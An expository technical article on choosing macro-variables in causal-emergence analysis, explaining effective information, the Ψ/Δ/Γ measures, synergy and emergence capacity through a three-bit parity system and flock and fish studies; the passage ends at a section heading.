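# Choosing the macro-variable in causal-emergence analysis

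## What causal-emergence analysis measures, and where the macro-variable enters

Causal-emergence analysis is a group of mathematical methods for comparing a description of a system that lists the state of every component with one that follows a variable belonging to the whole. The methods use quantities measured in bits to assess whether the whole-system variable is a better guide to the system's future than the components are. The two main versions date from 2013 and 2020.

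Emergence is an older and looser idea than causal emergence. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that writers have defined it in many ways and takes novelty as its defining mark, as with the shine of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom lacks. Causal emergence counts a property of the whole only if it affects what happens next.

### A flock and its variables

A flock of birds is a common test case. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) simulated ten birds, each with a position in the plane and a heading, which makes thirty numbers. They computed the flock's centre of mass from these numbers. Nothing in the numbers singles out that quantity, so they could equally have computed the average heading, the distance between the two outermost birds, or the number of birds flying north.

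The birds are the *parts* of this system, written X, with one coordinate per part. A *macro-variable*, written V, is a variable computed from the state of the whole system, possibly with noise. Rosas and colleagues call it a feature. A *candidate* is a macro-variable proposed for testing.

Both families of measures require that V *supervene* on the parts. In the statistical form that Rosas and colleagues use, V must not improve predictions of the future once the full present state of the parts is known. The centre of mass meets this condition because the ten birds' positions determine it. A slightly blurred reading of it also meets the condition, as long as the blur is independent of the birds. The published definition applies the same condition to past states, so a variable that spans several moments, such as the flock's average speed over the last minute, generally fails. The condition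 also excludes irrelevant series. For example, a church clock near the flock predicts its own future very well and no bird's state predicts it, but the clock is not an emergent property of the birds.

A *coarse-graining* is a rule that groups many states of the parts into one state of the macro-variable. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives temperature as an example, because many different arrangements of molecular movement count as one temperature. Grouping the states also groups the probabilities of moving between them, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) identifies the resulting transition table as what the 2013 theory requires.

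Not every grouping is allowed. *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (Hoel, 2016), the doctoral thesis that reprints the 2013 paper, gives the rule for two on/off elements. A macro-variable may group 00, 01 and 10 as "off" and leave 11 as "on", but it may not group 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, because telling 01 from 10 requires knowing which element is which, and a macro-variable must lose that detail. The centre of mass obeys the rule because it doesn't move when two birds swap places. So even a method that tries every grouping depends on someone first deciding what counts as a grouping.

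### Information that several parts share, or hold only together

*Mutual information*, I(A;B), is the number of bits that one variable gives about another. It equals H(A) − H(A|B), the uncertainty about A minus the uncertainty that remains after learning B. If a switch is equally likely to be up or down and always determines whether a bulb is on, the switch gives 1 bit about the bulb. A dial with 256 equally likely settings, each producing a different brightness, gives 8 bits about the brightness.

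The information that several parts carry about an outcome divides into three kinds. *Redundancy* is information that several parts each carry, as when two thermometers in one room both indicate its temperature. *Synergy* is information that several parts carry only together. For example, if a lamp lights exactly when two fair coins match, knowing one coin leaves the chance that the lamp is lit at 50%, but knowing both tells you whether it is lit. *Unique* information is what only one part carries.

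This way of dividing up information is called partial information decomposition. In the appendix to their preprint, Rosas and colleagues prove that redundancy, synergy and unique information, suitably defined, add up to the total mutual information. The scheme specifies how these quantities relate but not how to calculate them, and researchers have proposed several competing formulas.

### The three-bit parity system

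The coins and the lamp do not change over time, but a system that does can show the same effect. Rosas and colleagues give the simplest example, which they define for any number of bits, though three are enough to show the effect.

A system of three bits has eight possible states. Its *parity* is even if the number of ones is even (000, 011, 101, 110) and odd otherwise (001, 010, 100, 111). At each step the system keeps its parity with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, then moves to one of the four states of the resulting parity with equal probability. Each state of the same parity therefore has probability 0.225, and each state of the opposite parity has probability 0.025. All eight states are equally likely at the start, and they remain equally likely at every later step under this rule.

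Now suppose an observer sees only the first bit.

| First bit | Possible states with even parity | Possible states with odd parity | Chance that the next parity is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011 | 001, 010 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 101, 110 | 100, 111 | 0.5 |

Either value of the first bit leaves two even states and two odd ones, all equally likely. The next state is therefore even half the time, and each of the eight strings has probability 0.5 × 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.125, the same as if the observer had seen no bits. The first bit gives zero information about the next state, and by symmetry the same is true of the second and third. Seeing two bits also gives zero information, because the parity still depends on the unseen bit.

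Conversely, even someone who knows all three current bits cannot predict any single bit of the next state, because each position holds a one in two of the four even strings and two of the four odd strings.

The current parity, however, gives about 0.53 bit of information about the next parity, out of a possible 1 bit. The complete current state gives the same amount about the complete next state. The parity therefore carries all the predictive information in this system, and all of that information is synergy.

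That verdict depends on treating the three bits as the parts. An engineer could instead record the same system as first bit, second bit and parity without losing information, since these three values determine the third bit. But parity would then be one of the parts and would predict itself without the others, leaving no collective effect to find. The division of a system into parts is its *microscopic partition*, and Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence in their sense is always relative to one. They give electroencephalography as a practical case, because each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of brain sources, so the recorded channels need not be the parts a neuroscientist cares about.

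### Two families of measures

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, began the first family. Their measure is *effective information* (EI). The analyst sets the system into each of its possible states with equal probability, observes the state that follows, and computes the mutual information between the two. The analyst then does the same for a coarse-grained version, giving every macro-state equal probability, and takes the difference:

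causal emergence = EI(macro) − EI(micro)

A positive result means that the coarser description has the stronger causal structure, even though coarse-graining only discards detail. Rosas and colleagues point out that such a gain would be impossible with ordinary mutual information on a single set of data, where processing can never add information. EI can rise because the weights change with the scale. In one of Hoel's examples, seven states shuffle at random among themselves while an eighth always stays put. Merging the seven puts half of all the trials on the eighth, which raises EI from 0.55 bits to 1.

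The main dispute about this family is whether that shift is legitimate. Hoel defends equal weights by analogy with a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns treatments at random so that the result reflects what the treatment does, not how often people happened to take it. Rosas and colleagues object that the method counts everything the system could do, including transitions it never makes in practice, and that it requires knowing the transition probabilities exactly. The objection is serious for real birds but weaker for a logic circuit, which an engineer can put into any state.

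Causal emergence does not seem to depend on using EI as the measure. *Consilience in Causation*, a later paper in the same line of research, reports it under more than a dozen measures of causation and finds EI the most conservative of those it examined.

Rosas and colleagues started the second family. They leave the strength of the two descriptions aside and look for something that V predicts and no part does. With a prime marking the state at a later time, V is causally emergent when

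Un(V; X′ | X) > 0

Un stands for unique information, which is the information V carries about the system's future that no single part carries on its own. V is compared with the parts one at a time because supervenience guarantees that V adds nothing to all the parts taken together. A stricter version compares V with every pair of parts, or every group of some larger size. Unique information is hard to compute in large systems, so the same paper offers a shortcut called Ψ (psi), which is the information V carries about its own future minus the sum of what each part carries about V's future. A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive.

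"Causal" means different things in the two families. Hoel and his co-authors use it for what follows when someone intervenes to set the system's state. Rosas and colleagues designed their method to work on recorded observations as well, and there they use the economist Clive Granger's sense of causality, which is predictive ability. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm without causing it. Their formulas give results with an interventional reading when applied to data from interventions, but most recordings of flocks and brains don't come from interventions. Rosas and colleagues add that the two notions can differ greatly when some of the interacting variables are unobserved.

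So the families can disagree about the same variable in the same system. Parity is a model case of emergence for Rosas and colleagues, but it gains nothing in effective information, since the three bits and their parity have the same value, about 0.53 bit.

### Where the choice comes in

The formula of the second family contains V, and EI(macro) has no value until someone has fixed a grouping, so both require the macro-variable as an input. Rosas and colleagues write that to use their own definition, "one needs a candidate feature". In their case studies, they chose sensible candidates using knowledge from outside the measure. For the flock, they took the centre of mass from earlier work by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. For the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, they drew on an existing catalogue to list the types of moving or stable pattern present on the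 board. For brain recordings from macaques reaching with one arm, they used the output of a statistical model trained to estimate the position of the wrist from 64 electrodes.

In their 2023 review, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation of both families. They write that Hoel's theory needs a coarse-graining strategy beforehand. The alternative is to search for the grouping with the highest EI, which takes too much computation in large systems. They also write that somebody must supply the macro-variable before using the numerical method of Rosas and colleagues. Yet they credit Rosas and colleagues with a definition that does not depend on coarse-graining. Both remarks are right, because the first is about the numerical method and the second is about the definition, though the literature often confuses the two.

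One can use Un and Ψ to ask *whether a given V is emergent*, but the question makes sense only once V is specified. In the parity system, the parity is emergent and the first bit is not.

One can also ask *whether any V is emergent*, without proposing a candidate. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system has at least one emergent macro-variable exactly when its parts have synergy about its future. The three bits meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't identify an emergent V, such as whether the number of ones is even.

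The remaining question is *which V to look at*, and a good answer to the other two does not settle it. In the three-bit system, the number of ones is a variable with four values. It determines the parity, so it carries the same 0.53 bit about the future that no single bit carries, and it passes the test as well as parity does. All three bits together, treated as one variable, also pass. An analyst who prefers parity presumably does so because it is simpler, but that preference is not part of the definition.

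The eight states here can be split into two groups in 127 ways, one of which is parity. *Quantifying emergent complexity* notes that even small systems have an extremely large number of possible scales of description, and that most of them describe the system's causal workings badly, as a random grouping of a computer's logic gates would. Hoel and his co-authors define the right scale as the one where EI is highest, which is a clear rule but assumes that a best scale exists. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives*, an article on biological and other collectives, is more cautious, noting that it is often unclear which scale an analyst should prefer, "if any".

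## Testing a candidate that has been named

Once an analyst has chosen a macro-variable V, the method of Rosas and colleagues tests it with a short calculation. The analyst fixes the parts and a time lag, estimates a set of mutual informations, computes three quantities from them and checks their signs. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the parts, V and the lag, and each choice can change the answer.

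### Setting up the test

The parts come first because every later number depends on them, and the choice is often less obvious than it looks. The flock simulation holds thirty numbers for ten birds. Rosas and colleagues kept only each bird's distance from the centre of the environment, then replaced each series of distances with its step-to-step changes. Their parts were ten series of changes in distance, which left out the headings. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) defend this dependence on the parts as a feature of the theory, since a measure of how a whole relates to its parts ought to change when the parts do. That is fair, but it also means that a published value depends on the chosen parts as well as on the system.

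Next the analyst names V and checks that it supervenes on the parts and draws on more than one of them. The calculation does not detect a failure of supervenience, and would give a positive score to an irrelevant series such as the church clock. Rosas and colleagues prove that a variable computed from a single part can never be emergent.

The time lag is the gap between the present state and the future state that V must predict. The theory doesn't specify its length. The three case studies of 2020 used a single simulation step for the flock, 1,000 steps for the Game of Life, and lags from 8 milliseconds upwards for the macaque. In the macaque study, V lost its advantage over the electrodes at lags beyond about 0.2 seconds, so a test at a single lag can miss an effect that would appear at another.

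The analyst then estimates mutual information, which the method needs only between pairs of variables, such as V and its own future, or each part and V's future. For the main score, a system of 64 electrodes requires 65 such terms. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how all 64 channels vary together, which would take far more data than most laboratories have. This simplicity is the main reason researchers use the method on large systems.

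### Three quantities and what their signs permit

With a prime again marking the later time, and with Xⱼ standing for one part, Rosas and colleagues define:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V; Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ′) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V; Xⱼ′)

Ψ compares how well V and the parts predict V's future. Δ (delta) makes the same comparison for the future of each part and takes the result most favorable to V. Γ (gamma) is the most information V provides about the future of any one part.

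| Reading | What it permits one to conclude |
|---|---|
| Ψ above zero | V is causally emergent |
| Ψ zero or below | Nothing either way |
| Δ above zero | V exerts *downward causation*: it predicts something about a particular part that no single part predicts |
| Δ zero or below | Nothing either way |
| Ψ above zero and Γ equal to zero | V is *causally decoupled*: it predicts collective properties through information that no single part holds |
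| Ψ above zero and Γ above zero | V is emergent; decoupling remains open |

The first row holds because the parts, taken one at a time, can account for at most the sum of the information each carries about V's future. If V carries more than that sum, the excess is information that no single part has. The formal proof in the preprint's appendix instead shows that Ψ can never exceed the synergy of the parts about the system's future. That proof establishes only that the system has some emergent variable, so the first argument is still needed to show that V is one.

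Ψ can be zero for an emergent variable even when the calculation is exact, so an analyst who computes only Ψ can miss the emergence. Rosas and colleagues describe a variant of the parity system in which the parity of the bits sets the next value of the first bit, while fair coin flips set the others. The parity predicts the next first bit perfectly and no single bit predicts it, so Δ is 1 bit and the parity is emergent. Yet Ψ is zero, because the coin flips randomize the next parity and the current parity, V, no longer predicts it.

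All three quantities also have versions for a stricter test, which compares the variable with groups of k parts. A variable that is emergent at one group size is also emergent at all smaller sizes, as Mediano and colleagues note, so the test gets harder to pass as k rises. It also needs much more data, and most published results use single parts.

### The parity system worked through

In the three-bit parity system, no single bit carries any information about the next state, so the sum that Ψ subtracts is zero for every candidate V. Ψ then equals the information V carries about its own future.

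For parity, that is the 0.531 bit that comes from a 90% chance of staying the same. Γ is also zero, because even the full present state predicts no single future bit, so parity meets the condition for causal decoupling. Rosas and colleagues describe such a variable as a kind of statistical ghost, which persists although no part influences it or is influenced by it.

Suppose the analyst had thought of majority instead of parity, with V equal to 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. If majority is 1 now, the state is 011, 101, 110 or 111, and three of those four have even parity. The next parity is then even with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Three of the four even states have a majority of ones, compared with one of the four odd states, so the next majority is 1 with probability 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. Predicting the next majority correctly 60% of the time instead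 of 50% corresponds to 0.029 bit of information.

| Candidate V | I(V; V′) | Sum over the three bits | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Majority value | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system is the same in all three rows, so the difference in results comes from the candidate. Majority passes, although the rule that drives the system never refers to it, because it lines up with parity in six of the eight states and so carries a little of the same information. A positive Ψ shows that V carries some information about a collective pattern, but not that V is the pattern. The size of the score helps only when there is a better candidate to compare it with. An analyst who had never thought of parity would see 0.029 and might reasonably report majority as a weak emergent property.

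Ψ can be positive even when the parts do not interact. Take two light switches in different houses, each set at random and then left alone, and let V be whether they match. V predicts its own future perfectly, and neither switch alone gives any information about it, so Ψ is 1 bit. Each switch also predicts its own future perfectly, but Ψ counts a switch's information only if it is about V's future. The formula therefore classifies the pair as emergent, which many readers will find odd. This is a reason to want some evidence from outside the measure that V is worth attention.

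### The case studies of 2020

In each of their three case studies, Rosas and colleagues brought such evidence with them, though of very different kinds.

The Game of Life test used a board of 15 by 15 cells, or 225 parts. Each run began with two patterns facing each other, drawn at random from a glider, a lightweight spaceship (both of which move across the board) and nothing. The rules then ran for 1,000 steps so that the board could settle. V listed which catalogued types of pattern were present, regardless of their position. A program recognised them by matching shapes and failed to identify what was on the board in only 2% of the 50,000 runs.

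Ψ was 0.58 and V carried 0.99 about its own future, so the 225 cells together accounted for about 0.41. Γ was 0.009, which is tiny compared with 0.99, and Rosas and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be causally decoupled from the cells. The claim has to stay tentative because their condition for decoupling requires Γ to be exactly zero, and 0.009 with an error of 0.0002 is not zero.

For the flock, V was the centre of mass, as in Seth's work. The simulated birds steer towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest bird. The experiment varied the strength of avoidance. Ψ was positive in a middle range, where flocks form and break up and the centre of mass traces a smooth path, but not at either end. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and the centre of mass hardly predicted itself. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slow-moving centre that predicted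 itself very well, but the sum over the ten birds was larger still.

The macaque study used a statistical model's estimate of wrist position as V. This estimate supervenes on the 64 recorded channels because it is a function of their values at a single moment. The wrist position recorded by cameras could not be used because the electrodes miss some of the brain activity that moves the arm, so that position does not supervene on the channels. Rosas and colleagues trained the model on 60% of the data and computed Ψ on the remaining 40%.

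At a lag of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Of the three results, this is the best protected against the inflated scores that come from searching for a high value. The model learned to match the wrist, and no one adjusted it to raise Ψ. The held-out data also guard against a fit to accidents of the training recordings.

Brain signals change gradually, so almost any combination of channels will predict itself to some degree. As a further check, Rosas and colleagues shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the model on them, which gave a V with the same smoothness but no meaningful link to movement. Its Ψ was significantly lower. The claim about motor behaviour depends more on this difference than on Ψ being positive, because the sign alone would not distinguish a movement signal from a smooth but meaningless one. The study still tested only one candidate, and other variables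 decoded from the same electrodes might have scored as high.

### Why shared information pushes Ψ down

The rigid flock, with no avoidance, is the awkward case. The birds move together and their centre of mass is highly predictable, yet Ψ is negative because of the sum it subtracts.

If three parts each carry the same 0.3 bit about V's future and V carries 0.8 bit, then V carries 0.5 bit more than any single part. But Ψ subtracts the shared 0.3 bit three times instead of once, giving 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 bit.

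The problem grows with the number of parts. If n parts all carry the same information, Ψ turns negative once that information exceeds one nth of what V carries. With ten birds the threshold is 10%, and with 500 parts it is 0.2%. The problem is especially likely in living systems, where redundancy is common because it makes them robust to failures and noise.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, put back what Ψ takes away too often. Their first correction restores the information that all n parts share, which Ψ has subtracted n times instead of once:

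corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information shared by all n parts about V′)

In the example with three parts, this adds 2 × 0.3 bit and gives the right answer, 0.5 bit. Further corrections do the same for information shared by all but one of the parts, then all but two, and so on until nothing is double-counted. Each correction makes the test more sensitive but takes more computation, so the analyst can choose how many to apply.

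They applied the first correction to the flock model, using the 2020 settings, and to recordings of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, filmed from above in a shallow tank. V was the centre of mass throughout.

| System | Ψ as defined in 2020 | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid flock (no avoidance) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate flock | 0.63 | 0.777 |
| Scattered flock (high avoidance) | 0.335 | Barely changed |
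| Fish schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The candidate is the same in both columns. For ten parts, the correction is nine times the shared information, so the birds in the rigid flock must have shared about 0.23 of information about the centre of mass, compared with roughly 0.02 in the intermediate flock. This fits the rigid flock's motion, since birds circling in formation all provide the same information about the centre of mass.

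The fish results are more informative because Sas and colleagues expected a positive Ψ before they looked. The schools move much like the intermediate flock, and their original Ψ was close to zero (−0.01). But the visible schooling is also the only independent evidence that the corrected value, 0.98, is closer to the truth. Sas and colleagues also took the schools' Δ, which was still negative after correction (−1.10), as a sign that there is no downward causation. By their own criteria, a negative Δ doesn't justify that conclusion.

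### What the correction costs

The original Ψ is valid under any redundancy formula that meets a few basic conditions. The corrected version lacks this advantage because the analyst must choose a formula before computing it. Sas and colleagues chose the minimum rule, which sets the shared information equal to the amount carried by the least informative part. The rule is quick to compute, and they cite evidence that it behaves much like the alternatives when the variables follow bell-shaped distributions. But it compares only amounts of information, so two switches that each contribute 1 bit about a record of both positions count as sharing 1 bit, even though they contribute different bits. Under a formula that put their shared information at zero, the correction would add nothing back.

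The number of layers corrected also affects which flock scores highest. The intermediate flock still led after the first correction, but after all the corrections the rigid flock did, and the score fell steadily as the birds became less coordinated. Only about 0.12 separated the two flocks after the first correction, so fairly small corrections from later layers were evidently enough to reverse their order.

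The full correction helps explain the reversal. Under the minimum rule, the corrected score is the information V carries about its own future, minus the information the single best-informed part carries about that future. A flock that circles in formation scores well because its centre of mass is so predictable, and it is no longer penalised for birds that carry the same information. Sas and colleagues describe this as emergence driven by redundancy, and they ask for a finer exploration of the model before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Until then, the flock model does not settle which regime is the most emergent, even though the 2020 paper and Seth's earlier work agreed on the intermediate one.

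Studies of large systems commonly compare values of Ψ without regard to whether they are positive. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies Ψ to a network's learned summary of its own activity, and treats a more positive value as a higher degree of emergence even when the values are negative. This rule does not hold in general, because in the flock the original Ψ and the full correction rank the same two regimes in opposite orders.

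Comparisons within one system over time are more reliable, but a rise in Ψ is easily mistaken for a gain in V's information about its own future. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked Ψ during the training of a 500-unit network, using a three-dimensional summary of a trained layer as V. Ψ stayed negative throughout, even after they corrected for information shared by pairs of units, so they interpreted only its changes. Over training, Ψ rose by about 115 nats more than in control networks trained on scrambled targets (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A three-dimensional variable can hardly have gained that much information about its own future, so most of the rise must have come from the subtracted terms, where it amounts to about 0.23 nat per unit. Rajpal and Goodman allow for this by concluding that the summary's future became more predictable from the summary and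 less attributable to any single unit.

A negative Ψ may therefore reflect the estimator as well as the candidate, and examining the formula's two terms separately can help to tell which. I(V; V′) is an upper bound on Ψ and on every corrected version of it, because a correction only shrinks the amount subtracted. If that term is close to zero, as it was for the widely scattered birds of 2020, no correction can raise Ψ much above zero, though the candidate might still pass on Δ. If the term is large but the sum over the parts is larger, as in the rigid flock, the parts carry a good deal of information about V's future, but the analyst does not yet know whether V carries more.

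## Testing for emergence without naming a candidate

A negative Ψ is inconclusive about the candidate tested, and testing another may be inconclusive too. Some systems have no obvious candidate. Rosas and colleagues address both problems with their theorem linking emergence to synergy, which requires only the statistics of the parts. The theorem is the strongest reply to the claim that the analyst must always name a macro-variable first.

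### One condition for every possible variable

Their Theorem 1 concerns the synergy of the parts about the system's future, written Syn(X; X′).

Some V is causally emergent exactly when Syn(X; X′) > 0

A corollary sets a limit for each variable:

Un(V; X′ | X) ≤ Syn(X; X′) for every V that supervenes on the parts

Because of this limit, Rosas and colleagues call Syn(X; X′) the system's *emergence capacity*. Both results also hold for the stricter test, where the synergy includes only information that no group of k parts carries.

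Unlike Ψ, the capacity can rule out every macro-variable, including those nobody has thought of, if its value is zero. It can also show how much a given candidate misses. In the three-bit parity system, the capacity is 0.531 bit, but majority carries only 0.119 bit about the next state, which leaves more than three-quarters of the capacity unaccounted for.

The capacity is also 1 bit in the variant where parity determines only the first bit of the next state, a case that Ψ fails to detect. Mediano and colleagues add that the capacity is the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling. It is all downward causation in this variant and all decoupling in the original parity system.

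### Why existence says so little

The proof uses a macro-variable that the theorem leaves unspecified, the complete state of the parts (V = X). This V trivially supervenes on the parts. The information it carries that no single part carries is, by definition, the synergy of the parts, and Rosas and colleagues prove this equality as their Lemma 3. Any other V comes from processing X, and they assume that processing cannot add unique information, so no other V can carry more of it than the complete state does.

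Whenever a system has an emergent variable, the full list of its parts' states is one, so the existence claim can always rest on that same example. Rosas and colleagues call this a "trivial feature" and point out that researchers may want a variable that takes less information to describe than the complete state does. As the three-bit system shows, that preference rules out some candidates but doesn't determine which one to choose.

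| V | Bits needed to describe V | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.531 |
| Number of ones | 1.81 | 0.531 |
| Parity and first bit | 2 | 0.531 |
| All three bits | 3 | 0.531 |

The top three rows all meet the preference for a shorter description. An analyst could also require the shortest V that keeps the whole 0.531 bit, which would single out parity. This rule works here only because the individual bits predict nothing. In a flock, where each bird's position helps to predict its next position, a variable that kept all the information about the future would have to keep most of the detail about the birds.

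### Synergistic channels

A more specific method, from research on privacy, does return a variable. In *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019) considered a patient who wants a remote service to estimate her risk of a heart attack without learning any of her individual measurements. She can send a summary that is statistically independent of each measurement taken alone but still informative about the risk. They showed that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the most informative summary of this kind.

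Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define synergy in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*. They call a rule for producing a variable V from the system's parts a *synergistic channel* if V is independent of each part taken individually. Synergy is the most information that any such V can carry about the target. If the target is the system's next state, the calculation gives the emergence capacity and a V that attains it.

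Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through a small case. Take two fair coins and a lamp that lights only if both show heads. The lamp is lit a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about it is 0.811 bit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find every set of probabilities for the four outcomes that leaves each coin at 50% heads. These sets lie along a line. At one end the coins always match, and at the other they always differ.
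2. Keep only the ends of the line, because the best V always uses extreme cases.
3. Work out how uncertain the lamp is at each end. If the coins differ, the lamp is certainly off, which leaves 0 bits. If they match, it is lit half the time, which leaves 1 bit.
4. Mix the ends so that they reproduce the original probabilities with as little uncertainty about the lamp as possible. Here only an equal mix works, and it leaves 0.5 bit.

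The synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit. The variable V, which nobody had to propose, indicates which end of the line applies, that is, whether the coins match.

The same steps recover parity in the three-bit system. Each extreme case must contain states of only one parity to keep all 0.531 bit. The four even states leave every bit at 50% only if they have equal weight, and the same is true of the four odd states. The method therefore returns parity and excludes the other three variables in the table. The number of ones fails because a count of three reveals every bit, and the other two fail because they include the first bit.

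### What the method assumes

Theorem 1 holds for any synergy formula that meets a few conditions, but an analyst who uses the channels must use one particular formula. The choice of formula changes the amount of synergy even for the lamp, which has 0.311 bit under that formula and 0.5 bit under the minimum rule that Sas and colleagues used for their corrections.

In the disclosure paper, Rosas and colleagues compared their measure with five others on randomly generated probability distributions. Four of the five agreed closely, with correlations above 0.94 for every pair, while the new measure correlated with them at about 0.70. The new measure also tended to give lower values, so a positive value is a conservative sign of synergy. Because the amount depends on the formula, an analyst who reports it should name the formula used.

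Requiring the variable to be independent of every part is also much stricter than the original definition of emergence. A flock's centre of mass generally carries some information about each bird's position, so the method would not return it, even though it can pass the test based on Ψ. The method excludes majority for the same reason. It returns the best variable in a restricted class, and most variables that scientists use are averages or totals outside that class.

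The disclosure paper reports that, for two on/off parts, the best channel depends only on how the parts vary together, not on the target (here, the future). With two fair coins, the best channel always outputs whether they match, and the target affects only how informative that output is.

A system can easily have a positive capacity. With ten randomly set light switches instead of the earlier pair, V can record whether the first matches the second, the second matches the third, and so on. These nine answers contain no information about any single switch, yet they carry 9 of the 10 bits that describe the switches now and later. With a hundred switches, the figure is 99 of 100. Rosas and colleagues prove that the collective share of the information a system carries about itself approaches 100% as parts are added, as long as the uncertainty per part does not shrink to zero. They also find that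 the quantity is high in systems whose parts are only weakly related. A large system that holds its state is almost certain to have a positive capacity, so we can learn little about its organisation from a positive value.

A different formula can avoid this result for two switches by setting their shared information to zero. Each switch then carries 1 bit of unique information about the later state of the pair, and no synergy remains. But that later state can be summarized by whether the switches match, and the two switches have 1 bit of synergy about that summary. The formula would then give more synergy about a summary of the future than about the future itself, which breaks one of the conditions on which Rosas and colleagues base their proofs about Ψ.

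### The limit on size

For n on/off parts, the calculation uses a table of constraints with 2n rows and 2ⁿ columns. The table is 6 by 8 for three parts and 20 by 1,024 for ten. The Game of Life board in the 2020 case study has 225 cells, so its table would need about 5 × 10⁶⁷ columns.

Listing the extreme cases takes the most computation. With two coins they are the ends of a line, but with three bits they are the corners of a four-dimensional solid, and with ten bits the solid has 1,013 dimensions. The analyst also has to know the probability of each joint state of the parts, which Ψ does not require. Rassouli and colleagues offer approximate schemes that take less computation on large datasets, but designed them for independent samples, and the parts of an interesting system are seldom independent.

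In 2020 Rosas and colleagues hoped that later work would make the exact quantities computable in large systems. Six years later, Riedl and Rosas still describe the exact method as "a small-n instrument". They recommend a full decomposition only for systems of up to about five parts and consider it intractable for six or more. In a reduced version, the number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of parts, but each term still requires a calculation over every joint state.

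The range of substitutes has changed. Some researchers compute only the terms they need, or decompose small subsets, such as all triplets, and combine the results. Others use a summary measure, *O-information*, which gives the balance between synergy and redundancy. It can indicate more redundancy than synergy even in a system with plenty of synergy, so it cannot replace the capacity test.

Riedl and Rosas describe a pairwise test for the capacity for emergence. For each pair of parts, the analyst computes the pair's synergy about its own joint future, then reports the median across all pairs. Riedl applied the test to groups of ten language-model agents trying to make their guesses add up to a hidden number, and found a median significantly above zero.

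Riedl and Rosas note that the test detects only synergy between two parts. In the three-bit parity system, no pair of bits carries any information about the future, so every pair scores zero and the test misses all 0.531 bits. The test can also err in the other direction, because it compares a pair only with its own two members. A pair can score above zero even when a third part alone carries the same information. A positive median is therefore evidence of synergy within pairs, which is not quite the quantity in Theorem 1.

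The theorem's test is whether the synergy is above zero, but simple estimates of mutual information from finite data tend to be too high. Riedl and Rosas advise comparing the estimate with values from data shuffled to destroy the relationship under test. In practice, the estimate has to exceed those values, not just zero.

They also suggest running the exact method after merging many parts into a few modules. This makes the calculation feasible, but someone has to choose the modules.

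### The same system with different parts

That choice can determine the result, as it did for the engineer who recorded parity as one of the three parts. If parity replaces the first bit, the state 110 becomes "even, 1, 0". There are still eight states, and the probabilities of moving between them are the same.

| Parts | Information each part carries about the next state | All parts together | Synergy |
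|---|---|---|---|
| First, second and third bits | 0, 0, 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Parity, second and third bits | 0.531, 0, 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

One part now carries all the information that the whole system carries, so there is no synergy under either the minimum rule or the disclosure measure. The corollary therefore implies that no macro-variable of this system is emergent, including parity, which was the earlier model case.

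The change also works in reverse. Few people would call a device emergent if one of its bits kept its value 90% of the time and the other two were set by new fair coin flips at every step. But replacing the persistent bit with a record of whether the three bits together contain an even number of ones produces the original parity system, with its full 0.531 bit of capacity.

Rosas and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that a system might plausibly have emergence capacity in one representation and lose it after a change of variables, so they speak only of "emergence with respect to a given microscopic partition". With Theorem 1, the analyst doesn't have to choose V but still has to choose the parts, and in this example the choice of parts determines whether any V can pass.

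One proposal for a possible way forward is to study systems that have emergence capacity under all reasonable microscopic partitions, which may amount to a stronger type of emergence. The restriction to reasonable partitions is essential because any system can be treated as a single part. A system with one part has no synergy, so no system could have emergence capacity under every partition.

The parity system still does not qualify for the stronger type when the comparison is restricted to descriptions with three on/off parts. There are 40,320 ways to label its eight states with three bits. In 3,456 of them, about one in twelve, one of the bits is parity or its opposite, and under the minimum rule the capacity is zero in exactly those cases. The system would qualify only if there were grounds for calling all 3,456 unreasonable. There are no such grounds in the transition probabilities, which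 are the same under every labelling. There might be grounds in a physical fact, for example if each of the original bits sits on its own wire and an engineer can cut one wire without touching the others.

Riedl and Rosas make the more modest request that researchers justify the unit they use and report the result for at least one alternative. They state that theory does not specify what counts as a part, and note that in a language model a part could be a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) or a whole layer. For the three-bit system, one alternative could be enough to show that the finding depends on the description, but only if the researcher happened to pick one that includes parity.

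## Searching all groupings of states for the most informative one

In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed computing the effective information (EI) of every coarse-graining of a system and choosing the scale with the highest value, rather than testing whether the system has synergy. The analyst supplies the system's states and the probabilities of moving between them, and the search returns a macro-variable. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* notes that selecting the coarse-graining is part of the theory.

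### Eight states, one of them separate

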